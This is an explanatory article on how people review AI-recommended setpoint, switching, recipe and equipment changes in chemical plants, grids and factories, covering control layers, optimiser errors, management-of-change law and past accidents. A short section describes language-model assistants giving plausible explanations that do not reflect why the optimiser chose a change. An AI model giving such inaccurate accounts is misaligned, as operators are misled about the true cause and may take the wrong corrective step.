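# Human review of AI-proposed changes in industrial process control

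## What AI systems propose in plants, grids and factories, and who decides

In human review of AI-proposed changes, a person assesses a change that an AI system recommends for a running chemical plant, power grid or factory before it takes effect. The change may be a new temperature for a distillation column, a breaker to open on a transmission line, or a few lines of control code. The reviewer may be the operator at the console, an engineer or a supervisor, depending on the change.

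"AI" is a loose label in this field, covering statistical models trained on plant data, neural networks that quickly approximate physical simulations, and large language models, which generate text and can also issue commands through software. In *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, published by the trade magazine Chemical Processing, Mark Luciw of the consultancy ARC Advisory Group says that much of what vendors now sell as AI is older predictive analytics with new terminology. The label matters less to the person approving a recommendation than where in the plant's control system the change would take effect.

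### The layers of control

A plant runs steadily from minute to minute with very little human attention. Its basic unit of control is the control loop, which the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, divides into three parts. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a setpoint (the target value) and computes a correction, and an actuator such as a valve, breaker or motor carries out the correction. If a reactor should be at 80 °C and drifts to 79, the controller opens the steam valve a little. Most such controllers are PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers, which compute the correction from the size of the error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing.

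In a chemical plant or refinery, these loops run inside a distributed control system (DCS), the computers and consoles that operators use to run the plant and its basic controllers. Grids and pipelines extend over a region, so their operators use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems, which collect readings from remote sites and send commands back.

A PID controller uses one measurement to adjust one actuator, but in real equipment one adjustment can affect several measurements. Adding steam at the bottom of a distillation column, for example, changes its temperature, pressure and product purity together. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the process to adjust several variables at once. The control engineer Michel Ruel draws this contrast between PID and MPC in a panel discussion led by McMillan (2024) in *Ask the Automation Pros*. An MPC controller predicts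 how the process will respond over some period ahead, calculates the best sequence of moves within set limits, applies only the first move, then measures again and repeats. In many plants, those moves are new setpoints for lower-level PID loops.

An optimiser may sit above MPC. Himmel, Matschek and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*, describe it as a calculation that runs every few hours or days, takes in prices and a steady-state model of the plant, and returns the operating point with the best yield or profit. MPC then works to reach that point, and the PID layer carries out the moves within seconds. Machine learning can be used at any level, either to supply the model that a controller relies on or to replace the controller's calculation.

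Long before recent AI systems, controllers in many plants were already changing setpoints without anyone approving each change. Engineers approved the controller, including its model and limits, and an operator switched it on. An AI system that only recommends changes puts a person back into a step that older software often performs alone.

The safety instrumented system (SIS) is separate from all these layers. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. NIST notes that the SIS is often independent of the basic control system, so that a failure in one does not disable the other. In the simulated chemical plant in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026), the basic controllers recompute their outputs every 36 seconds, while the protective interlocks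 act only when the process crosses a hard limit, such as 3,000 kPa of reactor pressure or 175 °C, and then halt the plant.

Basic control holds setpoints and the SIS shuts the plant down, but some faults need a response that neither can provide. When a pump fails, for example, an operator has to start the standby, and when a heat exchanger deteriorates, an operator has to cut throughput. Researchers now want AI to help with this work. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested language-model agents on a simulated reactor and distillation column with eight basic control loops and 11 independent safety functions. Without intervention, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. The agents could issue operator-level commands but could not bypass the protective logic. For three of the four models, agents whose commands went through a validation step reduced the number of stops to between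 five and eight.

The fourth model, the small Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 stops with no validation, seven when fixed rules screened its commands, and 15 when a language model judged them. An independent SIS limits the damage from a bad command but doesn't improve the command. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that an agent can identify a fault correctly and still recommend a step that hastens the shutdown. A wrong change can also waste steam or spoil product for days without coming near a safety limit.

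### Operators, engineers and supervisors

Job titles and limits of authority vary between sites, but the division of labour is broadly similar. The console operator runs one or more units for a shift, watching the displays, answering alarms, adjusting setpoints within permitted ranges, and switching a controller to manual when it isn't working properly. The process engineer works over weeks and months, setting those ranges, choosing the models the controllers use, and working out why a unit has started to underperform. The shift supervisor has authority across units. When there isn't enough steam for two units, or an upset may require reduced production, the supervisor decides what to do and whether to call in an engineer. In a grid control room, the system operator, or dispatcher, does the console operator's job for a whole network.

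An AI recommendation can blur the line between the operator's decision about whether to make a move now and the engineer's work of finding out why the unit needs it. Brian Ashcraft, a control specialist at the chemical company Dow, told Chemical Processing that an operator who sees something he cannot explain "is obligated to turn it off". Ashcraft worries that operators will carry out a recommendation without knowing the cause of the problem. A fouled heat exchanger, an instrument beginning to plug and a shift in feed quality can all cause a reliable unit to underperform, and the same corrective move has different downstream consequences in each case.

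Dave Strobhar, a human-factors engineer, described to the magazine two operators who faced equipment failures on the same type of unit, both running under advanced process control (the industry's name for MPC and related methods). When a belt broke on an overhead cooler, one operator realised that the software would respond to the rising temperature by cutting feed, so he adjusted it by hand to hold the rate during the repair. The unit was back to normal within 20 minutes. The other operator saw a feed cut and could say only that the software had done it. This is an anecdote about conventional software, but both operators had the same formal authority over the controller, and only the first understood what it was doing well enough to use that authority.

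### Kinds of change

A setpoint change is the most common proposal and usually the easiest to undo. The operator enters a new target, the control loops move the process towards it over minutes or hours, and the operator can restore the old value if the results are poor. The change is easy to undo as long as the new value stays inside the operating envelope, the range of conditions that engineers have assessed and approved.

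Actions on a grid are often more abrupt. A switching action opens or closes a breaker, which changes which lines are connected. A dispatch action tells a generator to raise or lower its output. Power shifts almost at once across the remaining lines, including lines owned by other companies. NIST describes how the loss of one large generating unit can set off a cascading failure and a wide blackout that affects refineries and water treatment works; closing the breaker again does not reverse these effects.

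Changes to a recipe or to control code persist. Many factories and biochemical plants work in batches, each following a planned profile of temperatures and feeds, so an altered recipe affects every later batch until someone changes it back. An error in control code can go unnoticed until the situation the code was written for arises. Language models have been able to draft such code for some years. David De Sousa, another member of McMillan's panel, described researchers who gave GPT-4, a 2023 model, 100 prompts for control logic, some of them for safety interlocks, and in many cases got syntactically correct code. Today's models are much stronger, but correct syntax doesn't show that an interlock will trip at the right pressure.

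A change to equipment, such as a larger pump or a different valve, costs the most to reverse. It also changes the plant the AI system learned from. Michael Taube warned on the same panel that new valves, pumps or heat exchangers can skew a model trained on older data. Approving an equipment change may therefore make the next month's setpoint advice worse without anyone noticing.

Plants handle more significant changes through management of change (MOC), the formal procedure for assessing, authorising and recording a change before making it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued with partners in six other countries, suggests that sites feed AI recommendations into their existing change-management process.

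### Who must act for a change to happen

The same AI model can run in any of three operating modes, which differ in what a person has to do:

- Advisory mode: the AI recommends a change and a person decides whether to make it. If nobody responds, the plant stays as it is.
- Supervised closed loop: the AI writes its changes to the control system without approval of each one, while a person watches and can stop or reverse them. If nobody responds, the change goes through.
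- Unsupervised closed loop: the AI writes its changes and nobody is watching closely enough to stop a particular one. People influence it only by setting limits beforehand and reading the logs afterwards.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, most clearly distinguish a "gate", a person whose approval is necessary for any output, from a "switch", a person who can intervene in a process that otherwise runs by itself. An older and influential scale of automation places these side by side as levels five and six. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto. Although the two are only one level apart, an operator's silence blocks the change at level five and lets it proceed at level six. This matters in practice because operators busy with an alarm often don't respond.

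The greenhouse control system *IOGRUCloud* (2026) is a simple example of advisory mode. One sample recommendation, to lower the night temperature by 1.5 °C, comes with a reason, the number of similar growing cycles (23) and a stated confidence of 76%. The grower can accept the recommendation, dismiss it, schedule it for later or ask for an explanation.

Suppliers use their own terms for the modes. In one brochure, the engineering company thyssenkrupp Uhde lists an AI assistant as "open loop" and an AI controller as "closed loop". Control engineers also use "open loop" for a process that runs on fixed settings with no feedback. On the automation company Yokogawa's scale, operators at level four must take over whenever conditions leave a specified range. Yokogawa calls level five, which has no human interaction, highly idealised.

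The mode can vary from task to task within a plant. One site may let an AI controller adjust a furnace in closed loop while a different model only recommends changes to a nearby column. The same operator may then approve each change to the column but step in on the furnace only to switch the controller off. CISA urges particular caution where AI directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

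### A worked example: COMPAS

Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical producer, uses an advisory system called COMPAS at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. Evonik described the system in its company magazine in November 2026. One application is the production of 1-butene, a raw material that has to be separated from a mixture of very similar four-carbon molecules, which takes a lot of energy.

The engineers started with a conventional simulation based on physical models and measured material data, and checked it against operating data. Such simulations are accurate but can take hours, which is too slow for someone at a console. The team therefore ran the simulation in advance for more than one million operating scenarios and trained AI models to reproduce the results in fractions of a second. Historical records alone would not have been enough, because they cover only a small part of the conditions a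 plant could run in.

In daily use, the system reads current process data and, within seconds, shows the most efficient way to run the plant on a dashboard. The operator makes the final decision, so by the definitions above the system is in advisory mode and the operator is a gate.

By Evonik's own figures, steam use per unit of product fell by about 6% and CO2 emissions by more than 8.8% in the initial applications, and the team expects long-term savings of 9 to 18%. Operators of such plants traditionally make the product somewhat purer than the specification requires, as a safety margin, which uses more steam. COMPAS saves steam by finding operating points nearer the specification. Each accepted recommendation may therefore reduce the margin that used to absorb mistakes, including mistakes in the model.

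The article does not report how often operators accept or reject the advice. The steam savings suggest that they follow it often enough to matter. But an operator who weighs every recommendation would achieve about the same savings as one who accepts them all without considering them, until the model was wrong.

### When approval stops mattering

A company can openly decide to move a system from advisory mode to closed loop, as Google did with the cooling of its data centres. A system can also reach de facto autonomy without any such decision, when the rules still require approval but approval no longer affects what happens. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a scheme for describing how far AI agents can be trusted, similarly says that if human approvals are pro forma, the agent's real level of autonomy is higher than the policy states.

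The gate-and-switch distinction does not by itself separate meaningful review from automatic approval. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine", because nothing would happen without the signature. They accept that the person signing may lack the information, capacity or authority to make the role effective. An operator who approves every recommendation within two seconds is necessary for each change but does not affect which changes occur.

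Approval can also fail in the software. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), on AI systems that write and run programs, describes approval steps that record a person's click but give that person no way to change the action that follows. In a plant, the equivalent would be a dashboard whose "reject" button leaves another path to the controller open, or one that lets the recommended value change after the operator has approved it. An engineer can find such a fault by tracing the signal, but it is harder to find out whether a reviewer would have refused a bad recommendation, because a long record of approvals looks the same whether or not they would have.

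## How an optimiser arrives at a recommendation, and how it can be wrong

A recommended setpoint is usually the solution to an optimisation problem with a standard form:

minimise J(u), subject to L ≤ y(u) ≤ H

The optimiser chooses u, a set of inputs such as feed rates and temperatures, each within its own permitted range. J(u) is the predicted cost of running the plant at those inputs. Skogestad (2022) defines it as the cost of feed plus the cost of energy minus the value of the products, so a negative cost is a profit. y(u) is the set of process values the inputs would produce, such as pressures and purities, and L and H are the lowest and highest values that engineers allow. Because a model predicts both J and y, the inputs that are best according to the model may not be best for the plant.

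*A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings, 2026) works through such a problem for a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, a raw material for glues and paints. The optimiser chooses three feed rates, the fraction of gas to recycle and the reactor temperature. The plant makes little product if the feed is too slow, but material leaves the reactor before it has reacted if the feed is too fast. Recycling more gas improves the yield but uses more energy. Profit is highest with the reactor at about 154 °C and 57% of the gas recycled.

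### From sensor readings to a recommendation

*Real-Time Optimization for a Multi-Reactor Polymerization Process* (Kaufmann, Seeböck and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser that runs above the existing model predictive controllers in plastics plants owned by Borouge International, which employs the authors. The optimiser can repeat its calculation every one to five minutes. It first reads temperatures, flow rates and product composition and checks that the plant has settled, because its predictions are for steady operation. It then estimates quantities that no instrument measures directly. For example, it adjusts its estimate of how fast the catalyst is losing activity until the model's predicted production matches the measured value.

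Once the model has been corrected this way, the optimiser searches for the inputs that give the highest predicted profit within the quality and equipment limits and recommends them as new setpoints. In 2023, the first plant ran in advisory mode for several weeks before the company closed the loop.

Kaufmann and colleagues report that at a second plant the optimiser cut catalyst use without reducing output or breaking quality or safety limits. They also report that operators changed their usual targets to match its suggestions, and now run closer to the predicted optimum even when the optimiser is not in closed loop. Operators could adopt mistaken suggestions as their usual targets in the same way.

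Some apparent improvements are only measurement noise. In 1996, Miletic and Marlin warned in *Results analysis for real-time optimization (RTO)* that an optimiser might change the plant too often by responding to noise. In a later paper, they presented statistical tests for deciding whether a result is worth implementing.

### Physics-based, learned and hybrid models

A physics-based model starts from conservation of mass and energy and the laws of thermodynamics. It has few adjustable constants and often remains usable outside the conditions engineers have data for, but it takes a lot of time and process knowledge to build. If engineers don't know how a reaction proceeds, adjusting the constants won't make the model right.

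A learned model, often a neural network, fits the relation between inputs and outputs in plant records. It needs much less process knowledge than a physical model, but its predictions may violate conservation of mass, and its accuracy can fall quickly outside its training data. A hybrid model keeps the physical balances and learns only the unknown part, usually the reaction rates.

Engineers can also train a fast model on the output of a slow physical one, as Evonik did for COMPAS. The automation supplier Emerson (2026) says the oil company Aramco built refinery models from thousands of simulation cases calibrated with plant data.

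Suppliers of learned models argue that older models are too simple. Writing for the vendor Imubit in *AI optimisation in closed-loop control*, Tan (2026) says that conventional linear models can't represent ageing catalysts or long-term fouling, the build-up of deposits inside equipment. This criticism is reasonable, but a more flexible model that fits the data can still give bad advice.

Dake and colleagues trained hybrid and fully learned models on simulated plant data, using 20 networks for each case, with different random starting weights. On data held back from training, the typical error was about 2% for the hybrids and just under 5% for the fully learned models. The 20 networks in each case made nearly identical predictions, so an engineer would have had little reason to reject any of them. The researchers then used each model to find the most profitable setpoints and tried those setpoints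 on the simulated plant. The worst setpoints from a hybrid model lost just over 30% of the achievable profit, and the worst from a fully learned model lost more than 50%.

All the models were operating within their training range. The hybrids predicted concentrations well but got the underlying reaction rates wrong, and an optimiser has to calculate how profit changes when an input changes. A model given the correct form of the rate equations, with only the constants left to estimate, lost about 1.3% of profit, even with 1% measurement noise. Dow funded the experiment, which used one simulated process and tested the trained models without the continuous correction that Borouge applies. Even so, the results show that a good fit to plant data is weak evidence that a recommended setpoint is right.

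### Training a controller by trial and error

Reinforcement learning does most of the calculation in advance, while training the controller. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes its parts as a state, such as the current temperatures and concentrations, an action, such as adding more coolant, and a cost for each step. During training, the controller takes an action in a simulated plant, and the simulation returns the next state and the cost. An algorithm then adjusts the controller so that actions leading to a low total cost become more likely. Many repetitions produce a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for any state.

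Training an optimiser on a real plant would be slow and dangerous, and *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) points out that detailed simulations are often too complex to generate the large amounts of data that training needs. A fast learned model can supply that data instead. In *What the AFPM white paper says about adopting AI-based APC*, Buenemann says that her employer, Imubit, builds a neural network from historical plant data and then trains its controller on millions of simulations.

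Any mistake in the simulation carries over to the controller. If the simulated reactor cools faster than the real one, for example, the policy may add coolant too late. Bloor and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to train a policy on an approximate model and then continue training it on the real process. They also note that a common method of training a policy to respect limits meets those limits only on average, which is usually not enough in engineering. A reactor can exceed its pressure limit several times a day and still have an acceptable average pressure.

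### Why the best point is often at a limit

Feeding more material to a distillation column usually earns more money until the column floods, the product goes off specification or a pump reaches full speed. The most profitable operating point is then at that limit, which control engineers call an active constraint. According to *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026), keeping the process at such limits is usually the most important part of running it economically. *Surrogate-Based Optimization Techniques for Process Systems Engineering* (2024) states that in practice every process runs at the limit of at least one constraint. *ARRTOC* (2023), which presents a method for choosing setpoints that tolerate disturbances, gives an example in which the best operating point is where three limits meet.

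Small model errors matter more when the best operating point is at a limit. Near a smooth peak in the middle of the range, profit is almost flat, so missing the peak slightly costs very little. But suppose a product may contain at most 2.0% of an impurity, and the model's predictions are 0.1 percentage points too low. If the optimiser targets a predicted 2.0%, the product will contain 2.1%, and all of it will be off specification.

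The usual protection is a margin between the operating point and the limit. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) gives an example from antibody production, where the best share of one sugar structure, 35%, is also the lowest share allowed. A fixed margin reduces violations but keeps the process away from its most profitable point, so the paper's method adjusts the margin using live data.

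### Bad data, missing limits and old prices

An optimiser will often move towards conditions the plant has rarely run in, where a learned model has little or no data. Buenemann describes a response that changes sign between under-cracking and over-cracking in catalytic crackers, which break heavy oil into petrol and lighter products. More heat first produces more petrol, then starts to break the petrol down into gas. A model trained only on the cooler side could predict that still more heat would produce still more petrol, and the optimiser would recommend the extra heat.

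A faulty sensor can be hard to notice because the software adjusts the model to agree with it. If the production meter in a Borouge plant began to read low, the estimator could wrongly infer that the catalyst was losing activity. The optimiser might then recommend conditions suited to a weak catalyst when the catalyst was working normally. An engineer comparing the model with the meter would still see good agreement.

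The model may also lack a limit that people at the plant know about. Dave Strobhar, the human-factors engineer, told Chemical Processing that AI systems, like conventional advanced control, can act only on what they can measure. In a cracking furnace, carbon deposits build up at a rate that depends on the feed and how long the furnace has been running. A model that omits the deposits will predict the extra output from a hotter furnace but not the earlier shutdown for cleaning. Maintenance can create a similar gap within an hour. If a crew has taken a standby pump apart and nobody has entered the change, the optimiser may still recommend a feed rate that needs both pumps.

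Prices can make a technically accurate recommendation unprofitable. In Dake and colleagues' vinyl acetate plant, profit is 7.4% of revenue at the best operating point, and the ethylene feed costs about five times the profit. A 10% rise in the ethylene price would remove more than half the profit at the same setpoints. If nobody updated the price in the optimiser, it would keep recommending those setpoints.

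The objective can also go out of date. Borouge's optimiser has one mode for meeting a fixed production target cheaply and another for making as much as possible. If demand fell and the optimiser stayed in the second mode, it would recommend making more than Borouge could sell. The objective can also cover too short a period. Tan's article in the trade magazine PTQ (2026) describes a reactor in which harsher conditions raise output at first but wear out the catalyst sooner. Imubit's controller maximises profit over the whole life of the catalyst, and the company reports about 1.9% more yield over that period. If an optimiser used the same reactor model but maximised only today's profit, it would wear out the catalyst too quickly.

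### Selecting the model's own errors

Even when the sensors, limits and prices are all correct, the recommended option tends to look better than it is. An optimiser compares many candidates and picks the one with the best prediction. That candidate may rank first because it is good or because the model overrates it. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

Suppose an optimiser compares 100 combinations of setpoints, each of which would really save 3% of a plant's steam. The model's prediction for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Some predictions will be below 3% and some above, and the optimiser recommends the combination with the highest predicted saving.

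Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the average overestimate as σ × m, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and m is the expected maximum of an equal number of draws from a standard normal distribution. Cook, in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, puts the expected distance between the lowest and highest of 100 draws at 5.015. The expected maximum is half of that, or about 2.51, because the distribution is symmetrical, as Cook explains in a follow-up. With σ at 2 points, the average overestimate is about 5 points, so the dashboard would on average show a saving of 8% when the plant would get 3%.

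A wider search makes the overestimate larger. With 10 candidates it would be about 3 points instead of 5.

The overestimate is smaller when the candidates really differ. If the true savings also varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, Arbuzov's more general formula puts the overestimate for the best of 100 at about 3.5 points. The chosen candidate would be better than the average one, but by only about half as much as predicted. Smith and Winkler published a corrected table in 2007 for a choice among three options. The expected overestimate falls from 0.85 standard deviations when the options are equally good to 0.54 when their true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.21 when they are two apart.

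A plant model's errors are correlated. The model will make almost the same error at two reactor temperatures half a degree apart, so 100 neighbouring settings give far fewer than 100 separate chances to be wrong. An error that raises every prediction equally doesn't change which candidate the optimiser chooses. Limits make selection more dangerous. If the model wrongly predicts that a setting stays within a limit, the optimiser keeps that setting as a candidate, and it may look more profitable than any safe setting.

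A more accurate model reduces these errors but doesn't guarantee that the estimated benefit is right. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated assigning refugees to cities under conditions where no method could beat random assignment. The usual model-based evaluation still showed employment gains of around 60%. They also show mathematically that large false gains can appear even when a model is accurate, stable and well calibrated on past data, because the new decisions create conditions in which its errors are larger. An optimiser in a chemical plant also uses a model's predictions to choose setpoints, though the setting is very different. The predicted saving shown beside a recommendation is therefore poor evidence for it, and the plant has to measure the actual saving.

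### Explanations from language models

Some products put a language model in front of the optimiser so that an operator can ask in plain language why it recommended a change. The explanation may then come from a different process than the calculation that chose the setpoint. For example, an optimiser might cut the feed to a column because its model predicts flooding, while the language model attributes the cut to a high temperature in the same data. That explanation would sound reasonable, and the operator might try to correct the temperature instead of preventing the flooding.

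Heiko Claussen, chief technologist for AI at the software company AspenTech, told Chemical Processing that a language model asked directly to explain a controller is "just making up something". AspenTech has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells an assistant, AVA, that ties its answers to simulation. In one demonstration, a user asks about a crude oil unit running below its target of 25,000 barrels a day. According to the company, AVA records the controller's current state, simulates changes to different variables and ranks the results by how close each comes to the target. The user can trace every option back to a simulation.

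Emerson (2025), AspenTech's parent company, said users could ask AVA to identify bottlenecks using its planning and control software. In 2026 Emerson said the AVA platform builds physics-based models into its workflows. AspenTech also advertises a version that explains the logic, trade-offs and constraints behind its plant-wide optimiser. These are vendor claims, and the one customer trial that Chemical Processing describes was less encouraging. Brian Ashcraft said Dow's specialists felt AVA gave them little insight beyond their existing monitoring tools. Dow had not given it to operators because the cost was too high for the value it delivered.

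Researchers are building similar links. *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations* (Liang, Groll and Sin, 2026) connects a language model to a commercial simulator so that the model can run simulations from plain-language instructions. In *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models* (Xia, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026), agents compared simulations against a baseline before recommending settings for a pharmaceutical process. The paper reports that their advice was more specific and usable than what language models gave without the simulator.

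Other work focuses on checking what a language model proposes. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) found that the first controller tuning suggested by a small language model usually succeeded in the paper's tests, but it still advises plants to validate every tuning by analysis and closed-loop tests. *ADMITBench* (2026) proposes a common format for recording and evaluating such advice.

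A simulation can show that a recommended change would have the predicted effect, at least in the model, but not that the assistant gave the real reason for the change. An engineer can test the reason separately. If the assistant says the feed must fall because the cooling water is too warm, the engineer can put the normal water temperature into the model and run the optimiser again. If the optimiser still recommends the same cut, the warm water was not the reason.

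## Deciding which proposals need a formal change review

A site that uses AI advice has to decide which recommendations an operator may accept alone and which must go through management of change (MOC), because some take much longer to assess than others. An operator can assess a one-degree change in a minute or two, but an operating temperature outside the plant's past range may take several engineers a week. Most large chemical sites already have an MOC procedure, because regulators required one decades before control rooms began using AI advisers.

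### What counts as a change under US law

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) introduced its requirement for formal change review in 1992. The requirement is part of *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a regulation engineers often call by its number, 29 CFR 1910.119. The regulation applies to processes that hold at least a threshold quantity of a listed chemical, and to most that hold 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more of flammable gas or liquid in one place. Refineries and many chemical plants fall under it, but power grids and many factories do not.

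Under paragraph (l), employers must write and follow procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to facilities that affect a covered process. The only exemption is a "replacement in kind", meaning a replacement that satisfies the design specification. SAFTENG's trade blog post *Replacement in Kind… is it really?* points out that OSHA defined this exemption but never defined "change". Anyone who wants to skip the review therefore has to show that the new item meets the design specification.

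Under OSHA's current enforcement directive, which Alaska's state regulator, AKOSH, reproduces in its *Program Directive No. 24-04* (2024), a new gasket that meets the original specification, for example, needs no management of change (MOC) review, but one of a different material, shape or size does. The directive also applies MOC to changes that involve no new hardware, such as a revised maintenance procedure, a longer interval between inspections or a cut in the number of operators. If a predictive-maintenance model recommends inspecting a pressure vessel every four years instead of every two, the site needs an MOC review before it makes the change.

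The employer has to address five points before making a change. Suppose an optimiser recommends running a reactor hotter than its present range allows:

- Technical basis: the engineer has to explain why the change should work. The optimiser's predicted rise in profit is weak evidence, so the engineer also needs a physical reason or trial data.
- Safety and health: the reviewers work out what the higher temperature does to the reaction rate, the pressure and the load on the relief valves.
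- Operating procedures: someone identifies the written steps, ranges and alarm responses that have to change.
- Time period: the request states whether the change is permanent or a trial, and when a trial ends.
- Authorisation: the procedure specifies who must approve. OSHA leaves that choice to the employer, though laws on AI oversight may add requirements of their own.

The employer must also inform and train the operators, maintenance workers and contractors whose work the change affects before the changed part of the process starts up. If the change makes the operating procedures or the process safety information (the written record of a process's chemicals, technology and equipment) out of date, the employer must revise them.

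If a modification to a facility is significant enough to change this record, it also requires a pre-startup safety review, which is a final check that the equipment matches its design, the procedures are ready and the training is complete. OSHA (1996) clarified in a letter of interpretation that a slight modification may not need that review but still has to go through MOC.

The directive requires sites to keep records of changes to equipment and chemicals for the life of the process, as part of the process safety information. An employer may discard the MOC record for a procedural change after the next update of the process hazard analysis (PHA), which is due at least every five years. The PHA is a structured study of what can go wrong in a process and which safeguards prevent it. A site that wants to know in 2036 how AI advice changed its operating procedures in 2026 will have to keep those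 records longer than OSHA requires.

### Documented limits as the boundary

OSHA requires employers' process safety information to include safe upper and lower limits for quantities such as temperature, pressure and flow, along with the consequences of going beyond them. It also requires operating procedures to include operating limits and the steps for correcting or avoiding a deviation. Sites commonly set the operating limits inside the safe limits to give operators time to respond. For example, a reactor might have a safe upper limit of 180 °C and an operating range of 160 to 172 °C.

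Appendix C to the regulation, OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, uses these limits to separate routine adjustment from change. Operators need flexibility to adjust the process within the established parameters, but any operation outside them needs review and approval under a written MOC procedure. Those parameters come from the operating procedures, so formal review on this reactor starts at 172 °C, not 180 °C.

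An engineer who sets up an optimiser has to enter the same figure. If the engineer enters 180 °C because the documents call it the safe limit, the optimiser can recommend 176 °C and the operator's screen will show no violation.

Another passage in Appendix C makes the boundary less clear. OSHA lists "changes in operating conditions to improve yield or quality" among the sources of a change in process technology, and almost all of an optimiser's recommendations are of this kind. Under a literal reading, every yield improvement would have to go through MOC, even inside the limits, and operators would lose the flexibility that the appendix allows them one paragraph earlier. The appendix is non-binding guidance, and OSHA does not reconcile the two passages.

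A workable way to read the appendix is to ask whether the new condition is meant to last. An operator who moves the reactor from 165 to 167 °C to suit today's feed is running the process as engineers reviewed it. If the site adopts the optimiser's proposal of 171 °C as its normal target, it has changed its operating conditions to improve yield and reduced the margin below the operating limit from seven degrees to one. That change deserves a review even though 171 °C is inside the range. An inspector could read the appendix more strictly or more loosely.

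Limits on individual variables can also allow combinations that nobody has assessed. Suppose the procedures allow temperatures up to 172 °C and coolant flows down to 40 cubic metres an hour. Engineers may have assessed the highest temperature with normal coolant flow, and the lowest flow at a moderate temperature, but never the two together. Few operators would choose that combination, but an optimiser may well do so, because the cheapest operating point is often where several limits meet. The proposal would then pass every individual check. The hazard study therefore has to cover such combinations, or engineers have to add a joint limit on the two variables.

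### Rules from the EPA, the EU and the UK

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates many of the same plants to protect people and the environment beyond the site. *Management of change*, by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, reprints the EPA's requirements on training and updating records. They are almost word for word the same as OSHA's, so one MOC procedure can usually serve both. The EPA tightened other parts of its programme in 2024, mainly on subjects such as outside audits and safer technology, and announced in 2025 that it would reconsider them. The basic duty to manage changes remains.

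The EU's major-hazard law, the Seveso III Directive of 2012, requires sites to have procedures for planning modifications but does not set out OSHA's five points. It also requires operators to inform the authorities in advance of any modification that could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards. In Britain, the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations 2015 contain similar duties and still apply now that the UK has left the EU. Neither law has separate rules for changes proposed by a computer, so the site has to judge the effect of an AI system's proposal just as it would an engineer's.

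### What reviewers missed in four accidents

An explosion at Flixborough in eastern England on 1 June 1974 killed 28 people and did much to establish the case for formal change review. About two months earlier, staff at the Nypro chemical works had found a crack in one of six linked reactors that processed cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. They removed the reactor and connected its neighbours with a temporary pipe that had flexible bellows at each end.

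The official inquiry concluded that this bypass pipe gave way. Nobody had properly calculated the forces that the pressurised liquid would put on the pipe and bellows, and the site had no suitably qualified mechanical engineer at the time. Staff treated the bypass as a routine plumbing job to restart production, so nobody reviewed it as a new design.

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found a different failure at an olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana. CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) reports that a reboiler, a heat exchanger that supplies heat to a distillation column, burst there on 13 June 2013. The explosion killed two people and reportedly injured 167.

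*Why the Williams Olefins Geismar Plant Explosion Happened*, by the law firm Arnold & Itkin, traces the hazard to valves that Williams added in 2001. The plant used to stop production every few years to clean its fouled reboilers, and the valves let it clean one reboiler while the other kept running. Closing the valves cut the idle reboiler off from its pressure relief device. According to *CSB Reveals Final Report on La. Chemical Explosion*, the liquid propane mixture inside the offline reboiler heated up, and the pressure rose until the reboiler ruptured.

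*CSB Cites Poor Safety for Williams Explosion* (Burridge, 2016) reports the CSB's finding that Williams failed to properly manage or review two changes: the installation of the valves and the reliance on administrative controls to keep them in the right position. IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, concludes that a relief valve mounted directly on the equipment protects it better than seals and procedures do. CSB (2016) traced the missing protection to deficiencies over the 12 years before the explosion. The valves gave Williams the benefit it wanted throughout that period, so years of good results after a change do not show that the review was adequate.

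In both cases someone altered the equipment. CSB's *Management of Change*, a 2001 bulletin on two accidents from 1998, argues that MOC should also cover operational deviations, where staff run unaltered equipment in an unusual way. Most AI advice on setpoints and abnormal conditions is of this kind.

At the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, a storm cut the power while a drum was filling with heavy, tarry oil. The loss of steam left the drum about 7% full, with its inlet pipe plugged. The site had no written procedure for a partly filled drum, although an internal team had recommended one after a similar event in 1996. About 37 hours after the power failed, the supervisor and operators decided the drum was cool enough to open. The bottom flange felt cool, and temperature sensors on the outside of the drum showed about 230 °F, compared with 800 °F for a typical full drum.

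Only the material next to the wall had cooled. When the crew opened the drum, hot oil vapour escaped and burst into flames, killing six people. The CSB notes that heat-transfer calculations would have shown that the contents needed weeks to cool, but no engineer was at the meeting. A computer adviser with access to the same sensors would have had the same misleading readings. It could have helped only if it had calculated the core temperature, or if someone had asked what the sensors measured.

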